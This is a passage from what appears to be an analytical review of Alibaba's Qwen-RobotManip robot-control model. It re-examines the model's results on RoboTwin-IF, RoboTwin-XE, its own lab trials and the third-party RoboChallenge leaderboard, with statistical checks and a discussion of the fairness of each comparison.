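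- Operate-Stapler: the robot must either press a stapler or move it onto a coloured pad.
- Operate-Tabletop: the robot must ring a bell, press a stapler or pick up a named object.

The stapler group shows how the test works. The stapler, the pad and one or two other objects are there in every trial, so the camera images give no hint about whether to press or move. Suppose that half the instructions ask for each action. A model that always presses the stapler, and never fumbles, would score 50%. A score well above 50% is only possible if the model uses the instruction. By the same reasoning, a model with perfect grip and no understanding would score about 25% when it has to pick one object out of four. (Alibaba does not publish the actual split between pressing and moving.)

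Alibaba fine-tuned every model on RoboTwin's plain scenes and then worded the test instructions with sentence patterns that it had kept out of the training data. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* gives these success rates, in per cent:

| Model | Pick | Place | Mic and drawer | Stapler | Tabletop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotManip, Base | 79 | 57 | 42 | 90 | 93 | 72.2 |
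| Qwen-RobotManip, Context | 77 | 71 | 33 | 89 | 90 | 72.0 |
| π0.5 | 44 | 20 | 15 | 92 | 66 | 49.6 as printed; 47.4 from the five scores |
| StarVLA | 11 | 13 | 0 | 49 | 74 | 29.4 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 20 | 17 | 0 | 14 | 32 | 16.6 |

The printed average of 49.6% for π0.5 is almost certainly a mistake. Its five scores average 47.4%, and four of them match the gaps that Yuan and colleagues describe in their text. The fifth, for the stapler, would have to be 103% to bring the average up to 49.6%. Qwen's lead is therefore probably 24.8 points, not the 22.6 that Alibaba reports, so the mistake made Alibaba's own model look slightly worse.

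The number of trials is unknown. If there were 100 per group, which would fit the whole-number percentages, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be about 2.6 points. The lead would then be too large to be due to chance, but π0.5's two-point win on the stapler tasks could easily be.

The result of 92 still shows that π0.5 can act on an instruction when there are two options. It does much worse when there are four objects, or when the instruction describes a position relative to another object.

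However, a robot can score low either by choosing the wrong action or by failing to carry out the right one. GR00T N1.7 scored 14 on the stapler tasks, where random guessing with good motor control would score 50, so it must often have failed to complete any action. It also completed only 43.6% of ordinary RoboTwin tasks in plain scenes. Its score of 16.6 therefore shows little about how well it follows instructions.

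StarVLA completed 58.1% of ordinary tasks after the same kind of fine-tuning, and it scored higher than any other model on LIBERO-Plus's reworded instructions. But it lifted the correct one of four objects only 11% of the time, which supports the suspicion that a model can score well on reworded instructions by ignoring them. StarVLA doesn't ignore instructions everywhere, since it scored 74 on the tabletop tasks.

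In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate the two causes by also counting how often the gripper reaches the correct object. They report that on LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that sets new goals in familiar LIBERO scenes, π0.5 carried out the new instruction in 13.2% of trials and the old training task in 60.9%. This is good evidence, from a test run without Alibaba's involvement, that π0.5 has the weakness seen in RoboTwin-IF. It doesn't show that Qwen lacks this weakness, because Alibaba published no Qwen score on LIBERO-CF or on LangGap, a similar benchmark that Ji and colleagues also used.

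### RoboTwin-XE: the same skill on another robot

RoboTwin-XE tests how well a model trained on one robot can control another. Alibaba fine-tuned Qwen and π0.5 on demonstrations from a two-armed AgileX robot, then replaced its arms in the simulator with ARX-X5, UR5 or Franka Panda arms without training the models further. Alibaba kept the tasks, object layouts, camera positions and starting positions of the grippers the same, and used RoboTwin's Hard setting throughout. The arms differed in appearance, reach, and the number and arrangement of their joints.

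Alibaba ran each model with both joint and end-effector control. Joint control should transfer badly between robots, because the joint angles that bring an AgileX gripper to a cup will take a differently built arm somewhere else. End-effector control should transfer better because it specifies the gripper's movements, which Qwen expresses from the camera's point of view.

| Model and control mode | ARX-X5 | UR5 | Franka Panda | Average |
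|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotManip, end-effector | 42.9 | 22.8 | 5.9 | 23.9 |
| Qwen-RobotManip, joint | 37.6 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 14.5 |
| π0.5, end-effector | 11.5 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 7.5 |
| π0.5, joint | 24.6 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 9.2 |

Alibaba's claim of a three-fold improvement comes from this table. Yuan and colleagues divide Qwen's 23.9 by π0.5's 7.5, which gives 3.2. But 7.5 is π0.5's result in its weaker mode. Its better mode scores 9.2, which lowers the ratio to 2.6. Someone using π0.5 on all three robots could also choose the better mode for each one, which would raise its average to (24.6 + 10.0 + 1.1) / 3 = 11.9 and lower the ratio to 2.0.

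Alibaba compared the models using the same control mode, which is a reasonable way to study the effect of a design. However, a claim about "the best earlier model" should be based on that model's results with its best settings. Qwen wins on every robot under either comparison. When both models use joint control, it leads by a factor of 1.6, so its advantage does not depend entirely on the camera-based movements.

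The absolute scores are low. RoboTwin-XE uses the same fine-tuning data and Hard setting as RoboTwin-Clean2Rand, so comparing the two results shows roughly how much each change of robot lowers the score. With end-effector control, the Base version scored 60.8 on the original AgileX robot. Its score was about 71% of that on the ARX arms, 38% on the UR5 and 10% on the Franka, where it failed 94% of the time.

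Yuan and colleagues attribute this order to how similar each arm is to the AgileX arm. The ARX has six joints and looks much like it. The UR5 looks different but reaches over a similar area, and the Franka has seven joints and a longer reach. That is plausible, but the Franka figure may have another cause. *PointPilot* (2026), which reports a separate transfer test in RoboTwin, notes that some tasks there do not work on every robot and leaves one such task out of its averages. It is unclear whether Alibaba did the same. If it counted impossible tasks as failures, the Franka scores are too low for both models.

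A model doesn't necessarily fail on arms with seven joints, either. *SkelWAM* (2026) moved a model with a different design to ten new robots, and the model's success rates on the seven-joint arms ranged from 19% to 62%. The tasks were different, so these rates don't show how Qwen should have scored, but they suggest the joint count is an incomplete explanation.

Alibaba's description of the test as zero-shot and the robots as unseen is true of the fine-tuning, but not of Qwen's training as a whole. The pretraining data included real recordings from ARX, UR5 and Franka arms. Alibaba also added 24,808 hours of human-hand videos in which it had replaced the hands with computer-drawn robots of 15 types, including the Panda and close relatives of the other two arms. That is about 1,650 hours per type if evenly divided. The test therefore measures whether the model can perform newly learned tasks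 on a kind of arm already included in its pretraining data. This is a useful ability, but it is easier than controlling an entirely new kind of arm. The Franka had the worst score even though one dataset alone supplied 500 hours of Franka demonstrations.

### Eleven tasks on a two-armed robot

Alibaba ran its first comparison on real robots with an AgileX CobotMagic, a two-armed ALOHA-type robot. It fine-tuned Qwen on 22.9 hours of demonstrations, then ran five trials on each of seven familiar tasks and ten on each of four tasks with new objects, clutter or lighting. The table gives the number of successes.

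| Task | π0.5 | StarVLA | Qwen-RobotManip |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Familiar tasks, 5 trials each* | | | |
| Clear the table | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Stack three bowls in order | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Put a toy melon in a bowl | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Fold a towel | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Open a drawer, put a block in, close it | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Pass a disc between the arms and insert it in a slot | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Stack three blocks | 0 | 0 | 5 |
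| **Total out of 35** | **15** | **7** | **31** |
| *Changed tasks, 10 trials each* | | | |
| Put the named object in a basket | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Stack the left or right bowl as instructed | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Put a knife or spoon on a towel | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Put a banana on a towel under a disco light | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| **Total out of 40** | **15** | **0** | **35** |

With so few trials, the totals need error margins. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples, gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. For an observed rate p over n trials, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

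(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For the familiar tasks, this works out as:

- Qwen, 31 of 35: (0.886 + 0.055 ± 0.119) / 1.110, or about 74% to 95%.
- π0.5, 15 of 35: (0.429 + 0.055 ± 0.173) / 1.110, or about 28% to 59%.

The two ranges are far apart, as are those on the changed tasks, which are 74% to 95% for Qwen and 24% to 53% for π0.5. Qwen's lead on these eleven tasks is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

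The size of Qwen's lead on other tasks is much less certain. The formula treats the 35 trials as repeats of one experiment, but they cover seven tasks of very different difficulty. Qwen had 16 more successes than π0.5 on the familiar tasks, ten of them on the tasks with the drawer and the three blocks. The two models tied on bowls and towels. Treating the seven tasks as a random sample of household jobs gives a rough 95% interval of 6 to 85 percentage points for Qwen's lead. However, Alibaba picked the tasks, so the sample was not random.

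The bowl-stacking task is the closest match to RoboTwin-IF. π0.5 stacked bowls perfectly in the familiar task, but succeeded in only one of ten trials when the table was cluttered, the objects were new and the instruction referred to left and right. Qwen succeeded every time. This fits the simulated result that π0.5 struggles with instructions about position, but because three things changed at once, the test doesn't show how many of the nine failures came from the wording.

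### A second robot and 130 demonstrations

The comparison on a two-armed ARX robot is closer to how a small company might use a new model. Alibaba fine-tuned all three models on the same 130 demonstrations, 50 of unscrewing a bottle cap and 20 of each of four other tasks. Each model then had ten trials per task. The table shows, in per cent, how often each model reached the final step and then its average over all the steps.

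| Task | π0.5 | StarVLA | Qwen-RobotManip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put three fruits away | 2 / 53.3 | 0 / 13.3 | 3 / 56.7 |
| Put two blocks in a drawer and close it | 2 / 25.0 | 0 / 5.0 | 3 / 37.5 |
| Fold a towel twice | 1 / 20.0 | 0 / 0.0 | 3 / 30.0 |
| Pass a screw between the arms and insert it | 0 / 10.0 | 0 / 0.0 | 0 / 10.0 |
| Unscrew a cap and put it down | 1 / 40.0 | 0 / 13.3 | 3 / 53.3 |

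Qwen is ahead on four tasks and level on the fifth, but its margins are much smaller here. No model inserted the screw. Averaged over the five tasks, Qwen scores 37.5 for completed steps and π0.5 scores 29.7. Assuming that a robot which reached the last step had done the earlier ones, Qwen finished 12 of 50 trials and π0.5 finished 6. That difference could be chance, because the 95% intervals overlap considerably, at 14% to 37% for Qwen and 6% to 24% for π0.5.

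Qwen completed the whole task in 24% of the ARX trials, compared with 88.6% of the familiar trials on the ALOHA robot. Alibaba's averages for the ARX hide this gap because they give credit for individual steps.

(Alibaba also ran an experiment on moving skills from the ALOHA robot to the ARX, but compared Qwen only with altered versions of itself.)

### Did the rivals get an equal chance?

All models had the same training data on RoboTwin-IF and in the ARX trials, and Qwen and π0.5 both trained only on AgileX demonstrations for RoboTwin-XE. It is less clear whether the models had equal training data for the ALOHA trials, where Qwen's lead was largest. Yuan and colleagues say they fine-tuned Qwen on the 22.9 hours of demonstrations but do not specify what π0.5 and StarVLA were trained on. π0.5 must have had some suitable training, since it stacked the bowls in all five attempts. But if it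 had fewer examples of the drawer or block tasks, its zeros on them would be much weaker evidence that Qwen is the better model.

Scores on RoboTwin-IF depend heavily on how long a model is fine-tuned, so using the same data for each model does not guarantee that they were tuned equally well. In a separate experiment, Yuan and colleagues found that as fine-tuning on the plain scenes continued, Qwen's score rose well above π0.5's and then fell because Qwen was overfitting. They do not explain how they decided when to stop fine-tuning each model in the main comparison. Stopping Qwen near its peak and π0.5 after its own would widen the gap, even if unintentionally.

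π0.5's good score in RoboTwin's plain scenes is one sign that Yuan and colleagues tested with care. Another is that they had a better fine-tuning recipe for Qwen, which raised its RoboTwin-IF score to 73.1, but left it out of the main comparison to keep it fair.

The control mode may also have handicapped π0.5. In the ARX trials, all the models had to predict gripper movements. In RoboTwin-XE, π0.5 scored 11.5 on the ARX arms in that mode and 24.6 with joint control. Those trials were simulated and involved no ARX fine-tuning, so the penalty may disappear after training on the real robot. If it doesn't, the ARX results overstate Qwen's already modest lead.

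In a simulator, software checks whether the stapler is on the pad, so the result doesn't depend on anyone knowing which model is running. With real robots, people put the objects back and decide whether a towel counts as folded. Yuan and colleagues do not report hiding the model's identity from the graders or running the models in random order. A "National Pilot Base", whose name suggests government backing, supplied the robots and the space, but nothing indicates that it graded the trials.

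Blind grading would matter most for towels and cluttered tables, where success is partly a matter of opinion, and less for tasks with a clear outcome, such as putting a block in a drawer and closing it. Bias in setting up the scene is harder to rule out, because an operator who knows which model comes next can easily place a bowl a little closer to the gripper. It would take a lot of such help to raise 15 successes to 31, but far less to raise 6 to 12.

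### Can a developer's own test be trusted?

RoboTwin-XE is more open than the other comparisons to the objection that Alibaba designed the test knowing what its model is good at. Qwen's camera-based movements need accurate information about each camera's position and optical properties. A simulator provides that perfectly, and Alibaba also kept the cameras in the same positions on every robot. Those consistent positions help any model that works from images, not just Qwen. But the test leaves out one of the main difficulties Qwen's method would face in a real workshop, where somebody has to measure the camera positions and will get them slightly wrong.

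Zhixuan Liang, a core contributor to Qwen-RobotManip, was also one of the project leads for RoboTwin 2.0, the simulator that both new benchmarks use. That probably improved the benchmarks, and it gave Alibaba more experience with the simulator than most rivals have.

Large wins are common in this field on tests that researchers design themselves. On the ten-robot test in *SkelWAM*, the new model succeeded in 43.3% of trials and the best competing method in 7.1%. In *PointPilot*, the new model still lifted a roller in 79% of trials after a move to an arm called Piper, compared with 21% for X-VLA. Such wins can happen without cheating, because researchers usually build a test for the problem they have just spent months on and compare their model with others whose developers were working on something else.

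Alibaba responds that existing tests missed these abilities. The evidence supports this for instruction following. Fei and colleagues had already shown that models could keep succeeding on LIBERO with the instruction deleted. Two other groups have since built their own tests on the same principle. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) describes 11 real-robot tasks that share objects, containers and movements, so the robot needs the instruction to tell them apart. The real-robot tests in *UniWAM* (2026) include scenes where the same object requires different actions, and even a group called Place-Relative. Several laboratories independently decided that they needed this kind of test, so the gap it fills is probably real.

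This justifies building RoboTwin-IF, but it does not confirm the size of the 24.8-point lead. The Base version's largest overall lead over π0.5 on a test designed by outsiders was 19.0 points, so the lead on RoboTwin-IF is larger, but not drastically. Alibaba also published poor results for its own model, such as the 5.9 on the Franka and the failed screw insertions. It is therefore reasonable to believe that Qwen beats π0.5 at following instructions and at switching robots, but the exact margins are provisional until somebody else measures them.

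No outside group appears to have published scores on either benchmark by early December 2026. Yuan and colleagues hoped others would adopt the benchmarks, but for at least some time after the launch, the GitHub repository linked from their report contained only documentation, with no code or data. Anyone who wanted to run RoboTwin-IF would have had to rebuild it from the description.

Alibaba's RoboTwin-IF is likely to be confused with a separate benchmark of the same name by Ji and colleagues, which is also built on RoboTwin 2.0 and had not been released when they described it in November 2026. Their benchmark has 50 scenes with two instructions each, and both instructions start from the same simulated state. They trained a model called OpenWAM on demonstrations of only one instruction per scene, and it then carried out 99.0% of those instructions and 7.6% of the others. Qwen has no score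 on this benchmark, and the 72.2 from Alibaba's version cannot be compared with any of its results.

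## RoboChallenge: real robots tested by a third party

In RoboChallenge, the one real-robot test that Alibaba did not run itself, Qwen-RobotManip came first on the generalist track with a success rate of 45%, eight points ahead of DM0. That entire lead came from one of the four robot types.

### Who runs RoboChallenge

Dexmal, a Chinese robotics company, built RoboChallenge with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025), who describe the system in *RoboChallenge*, all work for Dexmal except two, who work for Hugging Face. The contest opened in October 2025 and has had a committee since November 2025. Emily Chen, who is Dexmal's general manager and a member of the committee, counts 41,969 trials so far in *RoboChallenge Annual Report* (2026), equal to about 140 complete entries.

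Dexmal also competes in this field, and in August 2026 it came first in RoboDojo, another test of robot models, according to 雷峰网's *没有全科优秀，具身模型别想进入百万小时*. DM0, the closest rival to Qwen on the generalist track, is probably Dexmal's own model. If so, Dexmal had a commercial interest in Qwen scoring low, which makes Qwen's first place more credible. But neither Yakefu and colleagues nor Chen names Dexmal's investors, so their accounts can't rule out that another contestant owns part of the organiser.

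### How a trial works

Alibaba entered a benchmark called Table30 v1, which has 30 tasks on or around a table, from stacking bowls to making a vegetarian sandwich. Each task belongs to one type of robot:

- ARX5, a fairly cheap single arm: 11 tasks.
- ALOHA, a Cobot Magic machine with two arms on a moving platform: 11 tasks.
- UR5, a durable single arm common in industry: 6 tasks.
- Franka Panda, another single arm: 2 tasks.

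RoboChallenge supplies up to 1,000 demonstrations per task, which developers use to fine-tune their models before requesting a test. The robots stay at RoboChallenge's site, while the model runs on the developer's computers. During a trial, the developer's program fetches camera images and joint positions over the internet, feeds them to the model and sends movements to a queue. The robot carries out the movements in order, and the developer can't withdraw a queued movement. Yakefu and colleagues chose this arrangement because they had found it extremely difficult to get other people's models running properly on unfamiliar hardware.

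RoboChallenge controls the robots and the grading, but it cannot check which model is running. Yakefu and colleagues admit that a developer could secretly use a separate model for each task where the rules require a shared one, or even have a person steer the robot. They trust developers not to, and encourage them to publish their models and code. Nothing suggests that Alibaba cheated, but to check Qwen's entry fully, outsiders would need the fine-tuned copies that ran in the contest as well as the pretrained model.

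RoboChallenge has more control over the scenes. In an early experiment, Yakefu and colleagues had three kinds of people set up the same tasks: the staff who had recorded the demonstrations, newcomers who had only read the instructions, and the developers of the models. The developers got better results. They seemed to place a box at random, but they learned from each run where it had to be for the model to succeed, and kept putting it there. The same bias could have affected Alibaba's laboratory trials.

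To prevent this, RoboChallenge keeps some demonstrations out of the training data and uses their first frames as starting scenes. The tester sees the frame laid over the live camera picture and moves the objects until the two match. Every model therefore starts from nearly the same scenes, although the lighting changes from day to day and the cameras drift slightly over time.

This method makes Table30 close to an in-distribution test, the kind of test that the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* criticizes. The tasks and robots are the same as in the fine-tuning data, and the starting scenes come from the same set of recordings. But Table30 is much harder than LIBERO, so the scores are far from the maximum and leave room for differences between models.

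Developers could also tune their models to the fixed starting scenes, because RoboChallenge publishes videos of earlier trials that show where the objects begin. Yakefu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they had seen no sign of models overfitting to these scenes.

### Scoring and the two tracks

Each model gets ten trials per task, or 300 in all. RoboChallenge reports a success rate and a process score, which it calls a progress score. A trial is worth up to 10 points, so a task is worth up to 100. Yakefu and colleagues give the example of opening a drawer:

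| Stage | Points | Needed for success? |
|---|---|---|
| The arm reaches the drawer | 2 | Yes |
| The gripper turns towards the handle | 3 | Yes |
| The robot pulls the drawer open | 4 | Yes |
| The arm returns to its starting position | 1 | No |

Each retry lowers the score by half a point, and the tester stops the trial after too many failed retries in a row. A robot that completes the task after several retries can therefore score lower than one that works smoothly but fails at the last step.

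Because the videos are public, outsiders can also check the grading. PRM-as-a-Judge's *Leaderboard* (2026) rescored the recorded trials with an AI evaluator in March, three months before Alibaba's launch.

On the specialist track, a developer can train a separate model for each of the 30 tasks. On the generalist track, one model must do all of a robot's tasks, so a full entry needs four models. Alibaba chose the generalist track and describes it as much harder. The results for π0.5 seem to support this, since its success rate was 42.67% as a specialist and 17.67% as a generalist.

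However, the two π0.5 entries differ in other ways. The specialist models learned from all the demonstrations for their task, while the generalist models had only about 50 per task. RoboChallenge's staff fine-tuned the specialists, and college volunteers fine-tuned the generalists. Some of the 25-point drop probably comes from having fewer examples, and some may come from having different people do the fine-tuning, so the drop doesn't cleanly measure how much harder it is for one model to learn many tasks.

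### The generalist result

Alibaba's report gives these scores for the generalist track:

| Model | Success rate (%) | Process score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotManip | 45 | 59.83 |
| DM0 | 37 | 48.43 |
| π0.5 | 17.67 | 31.27 |
| GR00T-MULTI | 15.33 | 32.29 |
| π0 | 9 | 20.22 |

The lead over DM0 is 8 percentage points, or 24 more successes in 300 trials. Alibaba advertises this as a 20% relative improvement, which is also correct (45 / 37 = 1.22).

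The 27-point lead over π0.5 is far too large to be due to chance. But it doesn't show how Qwen compares with π0.5 at its best, because volunteers, not Physical Intelligence, prepared the π0.5 entry. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on the contest's demonstrations but don't say how many they used. If they used all of them, Qwen had up to 20 times as many examples of a task as the volunteers' π0.5.

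The choice of demonstrations can matter as much as their number. 智东西's *榜单之外* (2026) describes a different contest, held in Shanghai in November, in which 15 teams had 48 hours to adapt the same open model to the same type of two-armed robot. One team added more than a hundred demonstrations of its own but did not beat its first-round score, because the new demonstrations matched the test poorly.

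The specialist version of π0.5 is a better comparison, since RoboChallenge's staff trained it on all the data. It had a success rate of 42.67% and a process score of 61.84. Qwen is 2.3 points ahead on success rate and 2.0 behind on process score, so they are practically level. This is a good result for Alibaba, because each of its four models had to split its capacity among up to 11 tasks, while each π0.5 specialist learned only one.

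### Lira, Atlas and the top two places

Alibaba entered the contest anonymously, under the codenames "Lira" and "Atlas". In a press release published by Mid-East.info, it later revealed that both were Qwen-RobotManip and said the model had topped RoboChallenge, without specifying a track. On launch day, Li (李) reported that the two versions had taken the top two places in RoboChallenge's "multi-task" evaluation.

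That can only refer to the generalist track. China Daily (2026) reported in January 2026 that Spirit v1.5, a model from the Hangzhou startup Spirit AI, led the RoboChallenge leaderboard with a success rate of 50.33% and a score of 66.09. Lira's 45%, five months later, was lower. The technical report states the track, and the contest lists the entry as Lira_generalist. But readers who saw only the press release could easily have concluded that no model did better on these 30 tasks.

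Atlas is harder to identify. Alibaba's table of results lists one Qwen entry, Lira, under the plain model name that the report uses elsewhere for the Base version. Atlas may therefore be the Context version, but neither the press release nor Li explains how the two differ. If Lira came first, Atlas second and DM0 third, Atlas's success rate was between 37% and 45%.

Entering two versions also gives a developer two chances at a lucky score. If the versions were equally good, the better score would on average be about one point too high, which is small compared with an 8-point lead.

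### Where Qwen gained its lead

The results by robot show how uneven the lead over DM0 is:

| Robot | Trials | Qwen successes | DM0 successes | Qwen rate (%) | DM0 rate (%) | π0.5 generalist rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARX5 | 110 | 51 | 50 | 46.4 | 45.5 | 12.7 |
| ALOHA | 110 | 46 | 21 | 41.8 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
| UR5 | 60 | 31 | 35 | 51.7 | 58.3 | 20.0 |
| Franka | 20 | 7 | 5 | 35.0 | 25.0 | 10.0 |
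| **All** | **300** | **135** | **111** | **45.0** | **37.0** | **17.7** |

Qwen has 25 more successes than DM0 on the ALOHA robot. On the 19 tasks for the other three robots combined, it has one fewer, succeeding in 46.8% of trials compared with 47.4% for DM0.

Yuan and colleagues attribute Qwen's strength on the ALOHA to two-handed coordination. On the eight tasks they identify as needing both arms to work closely together, Qwen averages 40% and DM0 about 16%, a lead they credit to the many two-armed demonstrations in Qwen's pretraining data. But Qwen also leads DM0 by 20 points (46.7% to 26.7%) on the other three ALOHA tasks, which are plugging in a cable, scanning a QR code and stacking bowls. That is nearly as large as its 24-point lead on the two-handed tasks, so coordination may not be the main reason for Qwen's strength.

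DM0's low ALOHA score may reflect a problem with its entry. DM0 beat the volunteers' π0.5 by more than 30 points on the ARX5 and UR5, but scored slightly below it on the ALOHA. Since one fine-tuned copy handled all 11 ALOHA tasks, a single problem with that copy or its connection to the robot could have lowered every score. Qwen's 41.8% is still a solid result, but its lead over DM0 is partly due to DM0's weak performance on this robot.

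The next table covers 11 of the 30 tasks, including the largest gaps in each direction. Each entry gives the success rate in per cent, followed by the process score. The π0.5 specialist results come from Yakefu and colleagues.

| Task | Robot | Qwen | DM0 | π0.5, generalist | π0.5, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a pen in a pencil case | ALOHA | 90 / 95 | 20 / 40 | 50 / 63.5 | 80 / 89.5 |
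| Stack five paper cups and shelve them | ARX5 | 70 / 83 | 10 / 54 | 0 / 31 | 0 / 48 |
| Sort electronic products | ARX5 | 50 / 60.4 | 0 / 18.4 | 0 / 22.5 | 40 / 68.6 |
| Sweep up rubbish | ALOHA | 70 / 84.5 | 30 / 40 | 10 / 46 | 20 / 46 |
| Open a box of fries and pour them out | ALOHA | 30 / 56 | 0 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 30 / 38 |
| Plug in a network cable | ALOHA | 30 / 51 | 10 / 26 | 0 / 0 | 20 / 65 |
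| Wipe a table with a tissue | ARX5 | 0 / 72.5 | 0 / 47.5 | 10 / 28 | 0 / 46 |
| Put a can opener in a drawer | ALOHA | 0 / 0 | 10 / 10 | 20 / 38 | 80 / 77.5 |
| Hang up a toothbrush cup | UR5 | 60 / 80 | 90 / 95 | 50 / 71 | 50 / 71 |
| Stack two coloured blocks | UR5 | 70 / 84.5 | 100 / 100 | 10 / 30 | 100 / 99 |
| Open a drawer | ARX5 | 0 / 47 | 90 / 95 | 50 / 80 | 40 / 60.5 |

Qwen's most convincing win is in arranging paper cups. It finished the task seven times out of ten, while even the π0.5 model trained only for that task never finished it. Chen's report, from the month before Alibaba's launch, still lists the task as a challenging problem. In a trial that Yuan and colleagues illustrate, the volunteers' π0.5 could not recover after a cup got stuck.

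The fries and cable tasks are weaker evidence, although Li lists both among the difficult tasks the model completed. Qwen succeeded in three of ten trials on each. DM0 never succeeded with the fries, but if three successes were spread at random over the two models' 20 trials, one model would get all three about one time in five. Among the five generalists in Yuan and colleagues' table, only Qwen succeeded with the fries. They call it the only model to do so, but the specialist versions of π0.5 and π0 succeeded in 30% and 40% of their trials.

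Qwen's worst result is opening a drawer, where it failed all ten trials and DM0 succeeded in nine. Qwen's process score of 47 averages 4.7 points per trial. In the drawer example, reaching the drawer and turning the gripper earn 5 points, so the arm probably got to the handle in nearly every trial, lost a few half-points for retries and never pulled the drawer open. Qwen also earned no points for putting a can opener in a drawer, a task that the π0.5 specialist finished in eight of ten trials. In Alibaba's own laboratory, Qwen had opened and closed a drawer in all five trials of a familiar task.

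The table-wiping results show the opposite pattern to the can opener. Qwen never completed the task, but its process score of 72.5 is the best of any generalist and higher than the π0.5 specialist's. It evidently got through most of the task and then failed near the end, where a little more fine-tuning might help. Pressing three coloured buttons in order was much harder, and neither Qwen nor DM0 earned any points.

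Yuan and colleagues also highlight six "challenging" tasks on which Qwen averages 36.7% and the best earlier generalist 5%. This comparison depends on which tasks are selected. Qwen won all six of these, but on six others (opening the drawer, racking shoes, finding green boxes, hanging the cup, stacking blocks and shredding paper), DM0 averages 85% and Qwen 48%. Across all 30 tasks, Qwen has the higher success rate on 16 and DM0 on 7, and they tie on the other 7.

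### How certain is the 8-point lead?

The simplest calculation treats all 300 trials of each model as independent. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 300 + 0.37 × 0.63 / 300) = √0.0016 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

The lead is twice its standard error, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 16 points. Qwen is therefore probably the better model, but its lead only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance.

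As with Alibaba's laboratory trials, the formula ignores differences in difficulty between tasks. To judge whether the 8-point lead would hold if RoboChallenge reran both models on the same 30 tasks, we can add up the variation within each task. This gives a smaller standard error of about 2.6 points, because many of the results are at or near 0% or 100%, where luck makes little difference. By that measure, the lead looks fairly safe.

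Someone choosing a robot model will usually want it for other tasks, so it matters how much the gap between the models varies from task to task. The gap ranges from 70 points in Qwen's favour (the pen) to 90 points in DM0's favour (the drawer), with a standard deviation of 31.6. The standard error of the average gap is 31.6 / √30 = 5.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −4 to +20. DM0 could easily be the better model on a different set of 30 tasks.

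Treating the trials as independent is also a problem, because a model's ten trials on a task use the same copy of the model and the same few starting scenes, often on the same machine under the same lighting. A slight camera shift may spoil all ten. Yakefu and colleagues found that before they standardized the scenes, one model's success rate on one task could vary from 0% to 100% between runs. They also report that the ARX5 and ALOHA arms break down much more often than the other two types, and that RoboChallenge pauses an entry for repairs and then resumes it.

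When n trials share a correlation ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent trials. For ten trials and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 1.9, and the standard error for a rerun on the same tasks rises from 2.6 to about 3.5 points. With a correlation of 0.3, it rises to about 4.9, and chance becomes a plausible explanation for the lead. The true correlation is unknown, but RoboChallenge could estimate it by testing the same model several times, weeks apart.

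Even this leaves out the link between tasks on the same robot. Qwen's 30 results come from four fine-tuned copies of its model, and DM0's 30 come from four copies of its own. With so few copies, one unusually good or bad copy can change the ranking, and DM0's ALOHA scores suggest that this may have happened.

Yakefu and colleagues foresaw some of these difficulties. They distinguish stability (one model gets similar results each time) from fairness (the ranking of models is reliable). The standard RoboChallenge procedure aims at stability. They also designed a procedure for comparing models, in which the tester prepares a scene and the system then runs a randomly chosen model without the tester knowing which. This would spread any camera drift or arm wear evenly across the models. RoboChallenge did not yet offer this procedure in 2025, and Alibaba does not report such a test against DM0.

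### Higher scores and a newer test

Qwen's 45% was never the highest success rate on Table30. The best published figures across both tracks have risen quickly:

| Date | Highest success rate | Model |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 42.67% | π0.5, specialist |
| January 2026 | 50.33% | Spirit v1.5 |
| May 2026 | About 60% | Not named |
| November 2026 | Nearly 70% | Not named |

Chen gave the May figure, and 智东西 reported the November one, adding that the lead had changed hands several times in the contest's first year. Most of these leaders were probably specialists, since it is easier to score high by training separately for each task. The best entry was about 15 points above Qwen a month before Alibaba's launch and is now almost 25 points above it, but these gaps reflect both the quality of the models and the advantage of training for one task at a time.

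It is unclear whether Qwen still leads the generalist track in December 2026. 智东西 does not split its figures by track, and a generalist would need only 46% to pass Lira.

The overall ranking also hides large differences between kinds of task. In figures from January, Chen lists different leaders for several abilities. Spirit v1.5 was best at simple picking, at 85%, and at tasks with hinges or racks, at 68.3%. π0.5 was best at sorting objects into the right places, at 52%. wall-oss-v0.1 led on tasks with steps in a fixed order, at 40%, and was the only model to complete the three-button task that Qwen failed. No model scored above 13.3% on soft materials such as cloth. Qwen later folded a dishcloth in three of ten trials, compared with one for DM0 and two for the π0.5 specialist.

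RoboChallenge already had a newer benchmark, Table30 v2, when Alibaba published its results. It adds 18 two-armed tasks, and RoboChallenge used it for a contest at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, with entries open from 15 April to 15 May 2026. Chen counts 96 registered teams. GigaAI's guide for entrants lists a robot called W1 alongside the ALOHA, ARX5 and UR5. Dexmal and the robot maker AgiBot also set up a test beyond the tabletop, in a realistic supermarket, where a robot must find its way to a shelf, take an item and carry it elsewhere, as 紫牛新闻's *IEEE机器人与自动化国际会议旗下智元世界挑战赛收官* (2026) reported in June.

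Table30 v2 does not seem to have replaced the original, because 智东西 was still using "Table30" in November for the ranking that began in 2025. Chen's plans for the second half of 2026 included a test called Real 100, a comparison of simulated and real results, and zero-shot testing. Alibaba's report has no Qwen score on Table30 v2. Qwen's lead over DM0 came entirely from a two-armed robot, so the 18 new two-armed tasks in Table30 v2 would be a good check on that lead.

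## Which design choices raised the manipulation scores

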